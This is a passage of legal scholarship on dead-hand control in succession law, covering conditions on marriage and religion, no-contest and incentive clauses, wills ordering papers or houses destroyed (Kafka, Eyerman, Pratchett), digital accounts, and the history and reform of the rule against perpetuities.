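The court saw no dead-hand control because Erla's plan applied the marriage condition only once, on the day she died. After that day, no grandchild could gain or lose money by marrying, divorcing or converting. Until then, the grandchildren had only a hope of inheriting, because Erla could have changed her mind. Under Max's original plan, which Erla replaced, an unmarried grandson would have received payments from the trust and lost them if he later married a non-Jew who did not convert. The court did not decide whether that plan would have been valid.

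The grandchildren might have seen it differently. All of them married after Max's death and before Erla's, so any who knew about the clause had a reason to obey it, though the record doesn't show who knew. The court's answer depends on Erla being alive and able to reconsider. If she had lost capacity in 1998, the check at her death would have been the same, but the clause would have kept influencing the grandchildren for five years when nobody could have changed it.

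Valdes applies the Illinois rule to two clauses against same-sex marriage, one a condition precedent and the other a condition subsequent. A clause that depended only on whom a beneficiary had married by the time the testator died would have a good chance of being upheld under the reasoning in *Feinberg*.

### Vague conditions and the Blathwayt estate

English courts have often dealt with such clauses by asking whether they are clear enough. In *Clayton v Ramsden* (1943), a beneficiary would lose her gift if she married a man who was not of Jewish parentage and faith. She married an English Wesleyan, who did not meet the condition on any reading. The House of Lords still held the clause void because its exact meaning was uncertain. One judge added that he disliked testators controlling marriages "from their grave" and would not be sorry to see that power disappear.

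A 1977 English Court of Appeal judgment (on BAILII) shows the difficulty with requiring a wife to be "of Jewish blood", which leaves unclear whether she needs 100, 75 or 50 per cent. Pardee's "our church" is also ambiguous. It could mean her congregation or her whole denomination, and "within" could refer to the bride's membership or to the place of the wedding.

The test is stricter for conditions subsequent, as *Blathwayt v Baron Cawley* confirms. People who already have property need to know exactly what would make them lose it. A condition precedent may pass the test if a particular claimant clearly qualifies, even if other cases would be hard to decide.

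In *Blathwayt v Baron Cawley* (1975), the House of Lords considered a will that ended the interest of any heir to the family's estates in Somerset and Gloucestershire who should "be or become a Roman Catholic" or who stopped using the Blathwayt name and arms. The testator died in 1936. Christopher Blathwayt, the first heir, joined the Catholic Church in 1939, and in 1940 a court declared that he had forfeited his interest. His son Mark, born in 1949 and baptised a Catholic as a baby, was still litigating over the estates in the 1970s.

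The House of Lords held that the Blathwayt clause was neither too uncertain nor contrary to public policy. Lord Wilberforce accepted that public policy should "move with the times", but he distinguished discrimination from a private person's choice of heirs. The result goes much further than *Feinberg*, because the clause influenced the religious choices of people who were not yet born when the testator died. The clause would probably have failed in Ontario, where the list of void conditions includes those that penalise a change of faith.

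### Disinheriting someone for a bad reason

Eric Spence, a Black man who had emigrated from Jamaica, died in Ontario in 2013. His will left nothing to his daughter Verolin, stating that she had not communicated with him for several years. Verolin swore that he had cut her off when he learned that the father of her child was white. A family friend who had cared for Spence supported her account. The first judge found the will racist and set all of it aside, which gave Verolin half the estate and left two grandsons named in the will with nothing.

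The Court of Appeal restored the will. Spence had attached no condition to his gifts, so nobody had to do anything wrong to carry out or receive them. Cronk also held that the court should not have heard outside evidence of Spence's motives, since disappointed relatives could invent conversations that he could no longer deny. She added that the private gift would have been valid even if Spence had written his racist reason into the will. The Supreme Court of Canada (2016) declined to hear a further appeal.

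Ontario law lets a parent disinherit a child for marrying someone of another race, but would probably not let the parent offer the child money to divorce that person. This distinction makes more sense if the law aims to stop testators from buying people's conduct than if it aims to discourage prejudice, because the disinherited child has lost everything. The court left room to refuse gifts to some recipients, citing a New Brunswick case that had voided a bequest to a neo-Nazi organisation. Racial restrictions in charitable gifts come under stricter rules.

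### What happens when a court strikes a condition

When a condition subsequent is void, the beneficiary generally keeps the gift without the condition. In the Restatement's illustration, the nephew keeps his rights and the college gets nothing. If Pardee's clause ended Walt's income when he made a marriage it forbade, and a court struck the clause down, Walt could marry anyone and keep the income, so a milder clause would have served Pardee's wishes better.

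Courts sometimes have to decide how much of a provision to remove. In 1945 the Illinois Supreme Court considered a trust that was to last until the testator's son George was widowed or divorced. The court deleted the words about divorce and kept the rest, so George, who died before his wife, never owned the property outright. In the similar 1975 case, the court removed the whole condition, reasoning that the mother would rather her son have the property while married than never have it.

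Drafters therefore have good reason to avoid conditions that continue after death. A testator can keep the will up to date and name the children who should inherit. In *Feinberg*, Michele's lawyer conceded that her grandparents could have done this. A testator who can't know whom the grandchildren will marry can at least have the condition checked once, at death, and add a gift over. Settlors can also choose the law of a more permissive state, although public policy limits that choice too (Weisbord 2022, *Trust Law's Public Policy Doctrine*).

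### Clauses against contesting the will

A no-contest clause takes away the gift of anyone who challenges the will and loses. It deters only people who have something to lose, so a testator who expects a son to sue has to leave him enough that suing isn't worth the risk. If the son's challenge succeeds, the clause is void along with the rest of the will.

No-contest clauses save families from expensive and humiliating litigation. Without one, the Spence dispute threatened to consume about a quarter of an estate worth just under $400,000. But these clauses can also protect a forger, or a carer who bullied a dying person into signing, by making the victims afraid to sue. Many American states compromise by not enforcing them against someone who had probable cause for the challenge, while Florida doesn't enforce them at all.

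Under the trust clause in *Tunstall v. Wells*, a 2006 California case, three daughters would all lose their gifts if any one of them contested the trust, so each had a reason to discourage the other two from contesting. Robyn, one of the daughters, asked the court whether the clause violated public policy, and the court upheld it.

A beneficiary of a trust that lasts for decades may want to sue over the trustee's conduct rather than the document itself. Gordon contrasts California's approach, which relies on public policy and fiduciary duty, with decisions elsewhere that enforce forfeiture clauses out of respect for the settlor's intent. If a clause punished every complaint, nobody would dare enforce the trustee's duties.

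### Paying for work or sobriety

*Incentive Conditions*, a law review note, defines an incentive condition as one meant to motivate a beneficiary to act in order to receive money. A trust might match each dollar a daughter earns, pay a bonus when she graduates, or stop payments if she fails a drug test. Courts have generally upheld conditions about smoking, drinking, education and work, unless the penalty or reward is so large that it is coercive. The note proposes that state legislatures authorise such conditions and set specific limits, so that families don't have to go to court to find out what is allowed.

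In practice, a formula can't account for why someone missed the target. A trust that matches earnings pays a banker more than a nurse, and pays nothing to a daughter who leaves work to look for treatment for her sick child. A strict drug-testing requirement may cut off money for rehabilitation just after a relapse, when the beneficiary most needs it.

*Letting Go of the Dead Hand* (Anani, Flubacher and colleagues) calls trusts with specific triggers and restrictions "the ultimate dead hand" and argues that many modern trusts encourage learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they feel they have no control. This effect is plausible but unmeasured, since the research on learned helplessness was not about trusts. A settlor can reduce the problem by stating a goal, such as helping a son stay sober, and giving the trustee discretion over how to pursue it.

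### Why a living parent may do more

While Pardee was alive, no court would have stopped her from telling Walt that she would pay his rent only if he married within the church. The Illinois Supreme Court said that Max Feinberg was likewise free, while he was alive, to offer his grandchildren money to marry Jews. It is not obvious why the same offer should become objectionable in a will.

One reply is that the living can be persuaded. *Posthumous Meddling* (Sherman 1999) examines this "continuing influence" argument, under which a restraint is objectionable if it lasts beyond the time when anyone could reason with the donor. Walt could have introduced his girlfriend to his mother, who might have liked her. Smolensky makes the related point that the dead can no longer change their preferences. A living parent also risks losing her son's company if she is stubborn.

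But this argument would rule out far too much. Sherman points out that a gift that ends if the beneficiary doesn't go to medical school also stays in force after the donor can no longer reconsider, and courts generally enforce conditions about education. Lorenz concludes that the importance of the beneficiary's choice must also matter. On this view, courts should refuse to enforce conditions about marriage, because marriage is a fundamental right, but tolerate conditions about less important choices. That explains more of the cases, but it brings back the problem of deciding which choices are important enough.

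It is also unclear how often persuasion works. Some parents never change their minds, and a son who expects to inherit may obey a living father more readily than a document. An earlier Ontario case, *Fox*, shows that a decision can be set aside even when the person who made it is alive and open to persuasion. A widow who was trustee of her husband's estate used her discretion to give the property to her grandchildren instead of her son, who had married outside the Jewish faith. The court set the transfer aside. One judge observed that her husband could have disinherited the son for the same reason. The widow could not, because she was using a trustee's power over property that her husband had left for their son.

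## Instructions to destroy property, and executors who refuse

While Pardee was alive, she could have burned her letters and nobody could have stopped her. Roman lawyers counted the power to destroy a thing among its owner's rights, and Black's Law Dictionary long defined an owner as someone who may "spoil or destroy" what is theirs. Strahilevitz (2005) notes in *The Right To Destroy* that the dictionary dropped those words in 1999. He thinks American courts have also moved away from recognizing this right, especially when the owner is dead.

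The usual reason for treating the dead differently is that they don't bear the loss. A woman who smashes her own piano can no longer play it, which is enough to stop most people. If she orders her executor to smash it after her death, she can play it for the rest of her life, and the loss falls on whoever would have inherited it. An order to give the piano away deprives her of just as little, but someone still receives it.

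The Restatement (Second) of Trusts gives the example of a trustee who receives $1,000 with instructions to throw it into the sea. The trustee holds the money for the estate instead, and must repay it if he throws it in.

### Houses that owners wanted demolished or sealed

Louise Woodruff Johnston died in January 1973, owning a house on Kingsbury Place, a private street in St. Louis. In her will she directed her executor to demolish it, sell the lot and add the proceeds to the rest of her estate. She gave no reason. Her neighbours sued to stop the demolition and lost at trial, but the Missouri Court of Appeals ruled for them two to one in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co.* (1975).

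The majority relied heavily on the cost. The house and land were worth $40,000. The empty lot would bring no more than $5,000, and demolition would cost $4,350, so the estate would keep $650 and lose $39,350. Adjoining properties would lose an estimated $10,000 in value, and a comparable new house would cost nearly $200,000. The majority also noted that the city had lost more than 14% of its housing units during the 1960s. The majority found no benefit to anyone, including Johnston, and held that the instruction to demolish the house violated public policy.

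Judge Clemens dissented. He saw no basis for calling Johnston capricious, because nobody knew why she wanted the house demolished. The beneficiaries, who stood to lose the $39,350, had never objected. The city was not a party to the case, and its landmarks commission had designated the street only after Johnston died, at the request of residents who apparently expected the demolition. Kingsbury Place already had one vacant lot, which was well kept.

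Clemens was right that the court saved money for people who hadn't asked for it. The neighbours would have lost as much if Johnston had demolished the house the year before she died, so their loss, though real, doesn't explain why her death mattered. The majority's better argument is that, while alive, she would have had to give up her own home to demolish the house.

Courts have also cited public policy both to allow development and to preserve old buildings. In 1926 a Connecticut court refused to enforce a will that barred buildings taller than three storeys on a valuable site in the centre of Waterbury, because the restriction would hold back the city's growth. The *Eyerman* majority later relied on that decision to save an old house. Strahilevitz suggests that the two cases have little in common except hostility to dead-hand control.

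The instructions in the English case of *Brown v. Burdett* (1882) would have left a house standing but mostly sealed. Anna Maria Burdett left it to trustees who were to block up the doors and windows for twenty years and then give it to named beneficiaries. According to *Trust law miscellany* (Pawlowski, 2022), she exempted the rooms where a housekeeper and his wife were to live. The trustees had to inspect the house every three months or lose their own gifts under the will. The judge, Vice-Chancellor Bacon, said little more than that he must "unseal" the property. He declared that Burdett had not disposed of the house for those twenty years, so the right to use it then passed as if her will had not mentioned it.

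*Dead Hand Control and Estate Tax Considerations* (Smolev and Jonathan, 2018) counts only a handful of cases in which executors were told to destroy property. Courts sometimes uphold the instruction. Anna Beck of Buffalo, New York, died in 1998, still owning the house where she was born. The city's urban renewal agency had tried to demolish it in 1973. Under a settlement with Beck and her sister, the house was moved to a new site, Beck would have it demolished after her death, and the city could then buy the lot for $100. When she died, the agency wanted the house kept, but the judge let the executor demolish it (*In re the Estate of Anna M. Beck*, published by FindLaw). Unlike Johnston, Beck had given her reasons, in a contract that the agency had signed. Her church, which would inherit what was left, also wanted the house demolished, and might otherwise have had to maintain an ageing building.

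In 1976 an Ohio court considered an owner's wish to have her house demolished so that it would never become a rooming house, like others nearby. The court accepted that demolition would not violate public policy, but still ordered the house sold to the local historical society. Pardee also lives in Ohio. Her order to burn the letters is easier to defend than a demolition, because privacy is an obvious reason for it and the letters are probably worth nothing to a buyer.

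### The argument for obeying

Strahilevitz wants courts to honour more of these orders. His main argument is that knowing what will happen to their papers changes how people behave while they are alive. American presidents used to own their papers, and many burned them. James Garfield, shot in July 1881, destroyed large parts of his files before he died that September. Congress ended private ownership with the Presidential Records Act of 1978, and a president now needs an archivist's permission to destroy even trivial records. Strahilevitz expects presidents to respond by writing less down, so historians would get complete but less interesting records.

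Strahilevitz makes a similar argument about unfinished work. A novelist who can rely on an executor to burn a failed draft may attempt something riskier. She also doesn't have to decide, while ill, whether to burn a manuscript that she would finish if she recovered. The painter Georges Rouault burned 315 of his canvases, and his daughter said he feared he would never have time to finish them. Strahilevitz adds that publishing what an author ordered destroyed comes close to forcing the author to speak, although the dead presumably have no constitutional right to stay silent.

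Nobody knows how much creative work the present rule deters, as Strahilevitz admits. Kafka wrote *The Trial* without any guarantee that someone would burn it. The privacy argument seems stronger, because it holds even if the rule doesn't affect how much people write. A diary can also expose living people who never agreed to appear in it.

Strahilevitz also disputes that destruction costs a testator nothing. Johnston could have sold the right to take over her house at her death and spent the money while she lived. If she had expected to live another ten years, a buyer using a 5% discount rate would have paid about $24,600 for the right to a $40,000 house. She gave up that money by keeping the house to destroy it. This argument applies only to a testator who knows such a sale is possible and would miss the money. He therefore proposes that courts enforce an order to destroy if the owner, while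 alive, publicly offered this future interest for sale and turned down the best bid. The offer would also alert relatives and neighbours while they could still argue with the owner.

Other scholars would restrict destruction further. Joseph Sax would stop owners from destroying important art and papers, but would let artists destroy their own work. Edward McCaffery calls the right to destroy an embarrassment to the law. Richard Posner and Adam Hirsch stress that a living owner can be persuaded and has to face other people's disapproval. Defenders of limits on conditional gifts make the same argument. Strahilevitz answers that if Johnston had demolished her house while alive, she would have had to move away, so she would hardly have faced her neighbours' disapproval. A living owner can also burn a painting at home and never tell anyone, whereas a will is a public document.

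### Kafka and Brod

Franz Kafka died in June 1924. After the funeral, his parents asked his friend Max Brod to go through his desk, where Brod found two undated notes addressed to him. Literary Hub's *Kafka's Last Wish, Brod's First Betrayal* reprints both. In one, written in ink, Kafka asked Brod to burn all his manuscripts, diaries and letters unread, and to ask other people for any they held. In the other, written in pencil, he spared six works, including "The Metamorphosis". Brod instead published the novels Kafka had left in manuscript, including *The Trial* and *The Castle*.

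Kafka's family were best placed to object, but according to the biographer Reiner Stach, his father signed a contract giving Brod the right to publish. Kafka no longer owned the letters he had sent to other people, so he could only ask for them back, and the wording of his note suggests that he knew this.

People often defend Brod by saying that Kafka chose an executor who had already refused. Brod said Kafka told him of the request a few years before Kafka's death, and that he plainly refused. If so, Kafka had time to find someone else. His companion Dora Diamant burned some of his papers in front of him when he asked, so he also knew someone who would obey. On this view, Kafka wanted to condemn his work without losing it.

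The evidence that Kafka wanted Brod to refuse is thin. Brod was the only witness to their conversation, and he described it to explain why he had published. Diamant met Kafka in 1923, probably after he had written both notes, so he probably could not have chosen her when he wrote them. The burning she described also suggests that he meant what he wrote, and Strahilevitz points out that a sanatorium patient could not easily reach the rest of his papers. Kafka could have withdrawn the request by destroying the two notes. He may have trusted Brod more than anyone else and hoped he would give in. If the conversation took place, Kafka should have expected a refusal, but that does not show he wanted one.

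Brod's decision did not depend on this argument. The Christian Science Monitor's *Franz Kafka* quotes him as saying that the value of the work "would have been enough to decide me". Most readers are glad of his decision, but that can't show he was entitled to make it, since an executor who saved a bad novel would have broken the same promise. Brod's secretary inherited the papers, and decades later they were the subject of a long lawsuit in Israel. The London Review of Books' *Who Owns Kafka* describes a proposal by lawyers for her estate to sell them by weight in a single package.

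### Nabokov, Larkin, Pratchett and Albee

Vladimir Nabokov asked his family to burn his last novel, *The Original of Laura*, if he died before finishing it. He died in 1977, leaving it on 138 index cards. His widow, Véra, neither burned nor published them. After her death, their only child, Dmitri, was both the person expected to carry out the request and the heir with the best claim to object if he didn't. He published the cards in 2009.

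As the English poet Philip Larkin was dying in 1985, he asked for his diaries to be destroyed, and his secretary, Betty Mackereth, shredded them page by page. His companion Monica Jones, who had the most reason to sue because she was the main beneficiary of his will, had already consented. The will contradicted itself about his other unpublished papers, so lawyers advised that his literary executors could decide what to do with them, and the executors kept them.

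The novelist Terry Pratchett wanted a steamroller to crush the hard drive holding his unfinished books. In 2017, two years after his death, his former assistant Rob Wilkins, who managed the estate, carried out the order publicly at a steam fair in Dorset. The steamroller did less damage than expected, and a stone crusher then destroyed the drive. A beneficiary might have asked a court to stop Wilkins beforehand, but could have claimed only money once the drive was destroyed.

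The playwright Edward Albee, who died in 2016, directed his executors in his will to destroy any incomplete manuscripts. The estate would not comment on whether they had done so, GBH reported in *Playwright Edward Albee's Incomplete Works May Never See the Light of Day* (2017). The estate did put his art collection up for auction, as the will instructed, according to Quartz's *Last will and testament*. An auction leaves a public record and raises money for the beneficiaries, so somebody would notice if it never happened. But nobody outside the estate can tell whether the manuscripts were destroyed or kept private.

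### Why usually nobody sues

A court normally examines what an executor has done with the deceased's papers only when someone with a stake in the estate complains, usually a beneficiary, an heir or an unpaid creditor. Creditors want assets preserved, and beneficiaries generally do better if a valuable manuscript survives. If all the beneficiaries want the executor to disobey an instruction to destroy it, nobody is left to ask the court to enforce that instruction. The state attorney general can enforce a charitable trust but has no such role in a private estate.

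An executor who obeys may run a greater risk than one who refuses. If Ruth burned a manuscript worth $1 million, the beneficiaries could ask her to compensate them for the loss, and she couldn't be sure the clause in the will would protect her. They would probably thank her for keeping it. A cautious executor therefore gets every beneficiary's written consent before destroying anything valuable, or asks the court for directions, as Beck's executor did.

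Pardee didn't leave her letters to anyone, so if Ruth doesn't burn them, they probably pass under the intestacy rules to Walt, Pardee's only child. Walt could object to the burning, or agree with Ruth to keep the letters. If he agreed, it is hard to see who could challenge the decision. The instruction to leave the letters unread is even harder to enforce, because Ruth could read every letter before burning it and nobody would know.

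Testators can make it more likely that their instructions will be followed. Simmons (2018), in *A Will for Willa Cather*, notes that a mere "wish" in a will is not legally binding, so the choice of literary executor matters a great deal. Even a careful choice may not protect the papers for long. The novelist Willa Cather restricted the use of her letters, and her successors disregarded the limits. Simmons proposes putting such papers in a trust with a named enforcer. Pardee could also have left Ruth $5,000 on condition that she burn the letters, with a gift over to Carl if she didn't. Carl would then have had a reason to check, although a court that objected to the destruction could also refuse to enforce the condition. The most reliable method is for the owner to burn the papers herself, though she then loses them early.

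### Deleting digital accounts

Suppose Pardee's letters were emails. Most American states have enacted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model statute that governs what companies must disclose to an executor. If a user chose who may see her account after her death through the company's online tool, that choice generally overrides her will. If she didn't, her will controls. If she left no instructions, the company's terms of service and the statute's default rules apply.

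By default, Ruth could obtain a catalogue of Pardee's emails, showing whom Pardee had written to and when. She would need Pardee's consent or a court order to obtain the messages themselves. Paper letters and files on Pardee's laptop do not have this protection. An executor can open a box of letters, and an executor who has authority over the laptop may look at the files stored on it.

These rules mainly cover disclosure. Ruth may ask the company to close the account, and she can go to court if it doesn't comply within 60 days of receiving the required documents. But if Pardee wrote "delete my email" in her will and Ruth never sent the request, the company would have no duty to act on a will it had never seen. The beneficiaries would have to complain, and they may be the people who want to read the messages.

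An online tool can delete an account without relying on an executor. Google, for example, lets users have their accounts deleted after a period of inactivity they choose, between three and eighteen months. This is more dependable than asking a friend, but because the setting responds to inactivity rather than death, it could also delete the account of someone who had spent a year in hospital. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, go further and imagine an AI executor that nobody could override, which they contrast with Brod.

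Deletion also removes only the copies that the company or the executor controls. The people Pardee wrote to still have her messages in their inboxes, just as Kafka's correspondents kept his letters. Some files are also worth money. If Pardee ordered Ruth to wipe a drive containing the only key to $40,000 in cryptocurrency, Ruth would face much the same problem as Johnston's executor, except that no neighbours would know about the destruction beforehand.

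## The rule against perpetuities: a time limit measured in lives

Pardee's family trust is meant to pay Walt and then each later generation for as long as the family lasts. For about three centuries, the common law kept private owners from creating trusts like this. Under the rule against perpetuities, a future interest in property is void unless it must vest or fail within a life in being plus 21 years. An interest vests when it is certain who takes the property and no condition remains. A life in being is a person alive when the gift takes effect, which for a will is the day the testator dies.

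This is a strange way to measure time, and it came out of disputes over land.

### Land that nobody living could sell

In 1285 an English statute let an owner grant land to someone "and the heirs of his body", an arrangement called the fee tail, or entail. Each holder had the land for life. It then went to the holder's eldest child or eldest son, then to the next eldest, until the line died out. A holder could sell the right to occupy the land for the rest of his own life, but when he died the heir could eject the buyer.

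According to Cronan's *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, much of the land in England was entailed by the fifteenth century. Holders could not easily mortgage or exchange it, and they had little reason to make improvements that would bring returns only after they died. A lender who accepted entailed land as security could lose that security when the borrower died.

The courts eventually tolerated a way out of the entail called the common recovery, a lawsuit that everyone involved had arranged in advance. A friend sued the holder, claiming to own the land. The holder called on a third man to defend the title, and the third man lost on purpose. The friend now owned the land free of the entail and passed it back to the holder. The disappointed heirs could claim land of equal value from the third man, but the holder had chosen someone who owned no land.

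Families responded with the strict settlement, under which no adult in possession of the land held the entail. The father held the land for his life, his grown son held it for life after him, and the entail belonged to the son's son, who was not yet born. The Ames Foundation's *English Legal History*, a Harvard course outline, describes how families renewed the arrangement. When the grandson turned 21 and wanted money to spend in London, his father would agree if they first visited the family solicitor, where the grandson gave up his entail for a life interest and a new entail went to his own unborn son. Families could repeat this indefinitely, but only if two living people signed again in each generation.

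### The Duke of Norfolk's Case

Lawyers also drafted conditional interests that a common recovery could not destroy, so the courts needed another way to limit them. They began to develop one in a case about the Howard family. In 1647, the eldest son of Henry Frederick Howard, Earl of Arundel, was Thomas, who was mentally incapacitated and unlikely ever to marry. The earldom would probably pass from Thomas to the second son, Henry. The earl therefore attached a condition when he gave Henry the income from the barony of Greystoke, through a 200-year lease that trustees held. If Thomas died without children during Henry's life, so that Henry inherited the earldom, the income would move to a younger brother, Charles. Thomas died childless in 1677. Henry, by then Duke of Norfolk, kept Greystoke, and Charles sued him.

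Three chief judges advised the Lord Chancellor, Lord Nottingham, that the gift to Charles was void because it tended towards a perpetuity. In *The Arguments of the Right Honourable, the late Lord Chancellor Nottingham*, Nottingham agreed that perpetuities "fight against God", since they assume more stability than human affairs have. But he said that Charles's claim would succeed or fail by the time Henry died. The earl had provided for sons he knew, and Nottingham thought an owner should be able to deal with family contingencies "within his view and prospect". He said he would stop allowing such gifts wherever "any visible inconvenience doth appear", which gave later judges very little guidance.

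Nottingham decided for Charles in 1682 and died soon afterwards. His successor reversed the decision, but the House of Lords restored it in 1685. The rule against perpetuities therefore comes from a case that upheld a dead man's restriction on his family's property.

Later judges set the number of years. Cronan cites a 1732 case that allowed lives in being plus a reasonable time, and a 1736 case that allowed up to 21 more years while a child grew up. By 1833 the courts had settled on 21 years whether or not a child was involved.

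### How the test works

The standard wording comes from John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor who published a treatise on the rule in 1886. It says that an interest is valid only if it "must vest, if at all, not later than twenty-one years after" the end of some "life in being at the creation of the interest". The words "if at all" allow the gift to fail, as long as it is known by the deadline whether it has. The word "must" means that vesting after the deadline has to be impossible, not just unlikely.

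The rule is easier to apply as a test. An interest is valid if one can identify a person, alive when the interest was created, and say for certain that the interest will vest or fail within 21 years of that person's death. Otherwise, it is void from the start.

Suppose a gift is made "to A for life, then to A's first child to reach 25", where A is Walt, who has no children when Pardee dies in 2027. Walt's own interest vests at once, but the child's does not, because no child exists yet. Walt cannot be the person the test requires, because he could have a daughter in 2040 and die in 2041. She would turn 25 in 2065, which is 24 years after his death and three years too late. Nobody else can be that person either, because everyone who was alive in 2027 might also have died by 2041. This is very unlikely but possible, so the gift to the child is void. After Walt's death the savings would go to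 whoever inherits what Pardee's will failed to give away, which means Walt himself, as her only child, or his estate.

The gift is valid if Pardee lets her grandchild take the money at 21 instead of 25. Walt's children must all be born before he dies or within a few months afterwards, and the law counts a child already conceived as alive. Each of them will therefore turn 21, or die first, within 21 years of Walt's death, which makes Walt the person the test requires.

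The same wording can also be void or valid depending on the facts when the testator dies. Becker (1986), in *Estate Planning and the Reality of Perpetuities Problems Today*, discusses a similar gift, to John for life and then to his first child to reach thirty. If John already has a thirty-year-old child when the testator dies, the gift vests immediately. If John died before the testator, all his children are lives in being, and any who reach thirty will do so within their own lifetimes.

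Becker reports that students get stuck on who the life in being is. An unrelated healthy baby won't work, because the baby's death has nothing to do with when Walt's daughter turns 25 and so can't guarantee that she does so in time. The official notes to England's current statute, the Ministry of Justice's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009), give an example in which an outsider does work, a gift to the first of A's great-great-grandchildren to play chess with B. B's life validates the gift because nobody can play chess with B after B dies. A gift to A's first child to become a doctor fails, because people can qualify at any age.

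### Fertile octogenarians and unborn widows

The rule does roughly what its defenders want when applied to Pardee's real clause. The income for Walt and his children is valid, because all of the children will be known at about the time he dies. The income for his grandchildren is void, because Walt is thirty-four and could easily have a child after Pardee's death who outlives everyone now alive by decades. The old rule would have ended the trust before it reached the grandchildren.

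The same reasoning applies even when Walt is too old to have children. Dukeminier and Krier's *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* gives the example of a trust that pays income to A, who is seventy, then to A's children for their lives, and then distributes the principal to A's grandchildren living at that point. The law conclusively presumes that A may have another child, so the grandchildren get nothing. W. Barton Leach, a Harvard professor who spent years ridiculing the rule, called this the fertile octogenarian.

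Leach also named the problem of the unborn widow. A testator leaves income to his son for life, then to the son's widow for life, then the principal to the son's descendants living when she dies. The son is forty-five and married to a woman his own age. But his wife might die, and at seventy he might marry a woman of twenty-four, who was not born when the testator died. She could outlive him by sixty years. That possibility makes the gift to the descendants void, however healthy the present wife is. A careful drafter could have avoided this by naming the present wife in the will.

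Gifts to a group are especially vulnerable to this rule. If Pardee left the principal to all of Walt's children who reach 25, and one of them might reach that age after the time limit, the gift would fail for all of them.

Many lawyers never mastered the rule. In 1961 the Supreme Court of California found that a lawyer whose document violated it had not fallen below the ordinary standard of skill for lawyers. Drafters usually protect themselves with a saving clause, which ends every trust in the document before the period runs out and specifies who then receives the property. Becker warns that these clauses save the gift but compromise the owner's plan to some extent, because a standard form is written without knowledge of what the owner would have preferred.

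Reported cases on the rule were rare, seldom as many as one a year in any state. But as Becker points out, a defective will leads to a case only if the family quarrels, the estate is worth fighting over and a lawyer notices the violation, so the small number of cases is weak evidence of how many wills were defective.

### A limit on vesting, and only indirectly on duration

The rule limits how long it may remain uncertain who owns what, though people often describe it as a limit on how long a trust may last. Suppose Pardee leaves income to Walt for life, then to Walt's children for their lives, then the principal to Ruth. Ruth's interest vests on the day Pardee dies. It is hers from then on, and if she dies before receiving the principal, her interest passes under her will. If Walt, at fifty, has a daughter in 2043 who lives to ninety-five, the trust ends in 2138, after 111 years, and still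 complies with the rule.

*The Moribund Rule Against Perpetuities* describes *In re Estate of Chun Quan Yee Hop*, a case about a will that put off the final distribution until the testator's wife died or thirty years had passed, whichever came later. Thirty years is much less than 111, but it is more than 21, and every life in being might end in the first few years, so the provision violated the rule.

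The rule still affects duration. Once the period ends, everyone with a claim to the property is identifiable, and together they can end the trust. Sitkoff (2005) notes in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* that the settlor cannot prevent this. If the beneficiaries don't end the trust, the trustee pays out the principal when the last life interest ends.

The rule's other traditional purpose was to keep property on the market, but a modern trust hardly needs a time limit for that, because the trustee can normally sell a house or shares and hold the money on the same terms. The main remaining reason for the rule is to limit control by the dead.

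### Why charities are largely exempt

Pardee's evening class can run forever because the gift vests once the bank holds the $200,000 for a charitable purpose, and nobody is waiting to learn which descendant will take it. The law also tolerates the permanence because the public benefits. Each generation of students gains from the fund, whereas Walt's great-grandchildren would have money that their parents could never have chosen to spend or give away.

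The exemption covers a gift over from one charity to another. In one of the Ministry of Justice's examples, a painting goes to one charity on condition that the public can see it, and to a second charity if the first breaks the condition. The second charity's right can take effect even centuries later. But the time limit applies when property would pass from private owners to a charity. In another example from the notes, a piano belongs to A's grandchildren on condition that none of them becomes a solicitor by the age of thirty, and a charity takes it if one does.

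A scheme isn't charitable just because someone calls it that. Sitkoff describes a Texas will that directed trustees to accumulate income for 346 years and then provide a million-dollar trust fund for every American adult. The court held in 2004 that this purpose was not charitable, so the rule applied and the gift was void.

### Waiting, rewriting and fixed periods

Leach argued that courts should wait to see what happened instead of striking down a gift for what might happen. Pennsylvania had enacted this rule in 1947, and by 1971 five more states, including Ohio, had adopted it for the full perpetuities period. Lewis Simes, a Michigan professor, objected that nobody would know for decades whether a gift was valid, that it was unclear whose lives should measure the waiting period, and that the reform favoured the dead hand. Dukeminier and Krier think that the practical problems he predicted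 turned out to be minor, but that he was right about the dead hand.

Courts can also rewrite the offending words. In *Chun Quan Yee Hop* the judges reduced thirty years to 21 and saved the gift.

The Uniform Law Commissioners combined these approaches in the Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities, which they promulgated in 1986. Under the rule, an interest is valid if it satisfies the old test or actually vests within 90 years, and a court must rewrite any interest that does neither. The rule's chief drafter, Waggoner, defended its main novelty, the 90-year waiting period, in an article also titled *The Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities*. The drafters chose 90 years because they estimated that waiting out actual lives would take about that long on average, and a fixed period is easier to track than the lives of many people.

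England took longer to stop measuring the limit in lives. In 1964 Parliament loosened the rule by adding wait-and-see and letting settlors choose a fixed period of up to 80 years. It did not repeal the rule, although Lam dates Britain's repeal to that year. The 2009 Act replaced all the old periods with a single period of 125 years for most new trusts. The Law Commission had recommended 125 years as roughly the longest period a drafter could already obtain.

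For the gift to Walt and then to his first child to reach 25, the versions compare as follows.

| Version of the rule | What happens to the child's gift |
|---|---|
| Common law | Void when Pardee dies |
| Wait-and-see, using lives | Good if a child reaches 25 within 21 years of Walt's death |
| Judicial rewriting | The court can lower the age to 21 |
| Uniform Statutory Rule | Good if a child reaches 25 within 90 years of Pardee's death; otherwise a court rewrites it |
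| England, 2009 Act | Good if a child reaches 25 within 125 years of Pardee's death |

Many American states have since gone further and removed the limit for trusts altogether.

### Saving up the income: Thellusson and Burt

A settlor can obey the rule against perpetuities and still keep a fortune from everyone for a lifetime by telling the trustee to add the income to the fund instead of paying it out. Peter Thellusson, a rich London merchant, left most of his estate on these terms when he died in 1797. The income was to accumulate until all nine of the male descendants living at his death had died, so none of them would receive anything from the fund. It would then go to his eldest surviving male descendant.

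The family challenged the will and lost. In *Thellusson v. Woodford* (1805), the House of Lords held that income could accumulate for as long as the rule let an owner postpone vesting, and that the measuring lives did not have to belong to beneficiaries. One estimate had the fund growing from £600,000 to between £19 million and £38.4 million, and people feared that such trusts would absorb the country's wealth. Parliament had therefore passed a statute in 1800 that limited future accumulations to a few shorter periods, such as 21 years after the settlor's death.

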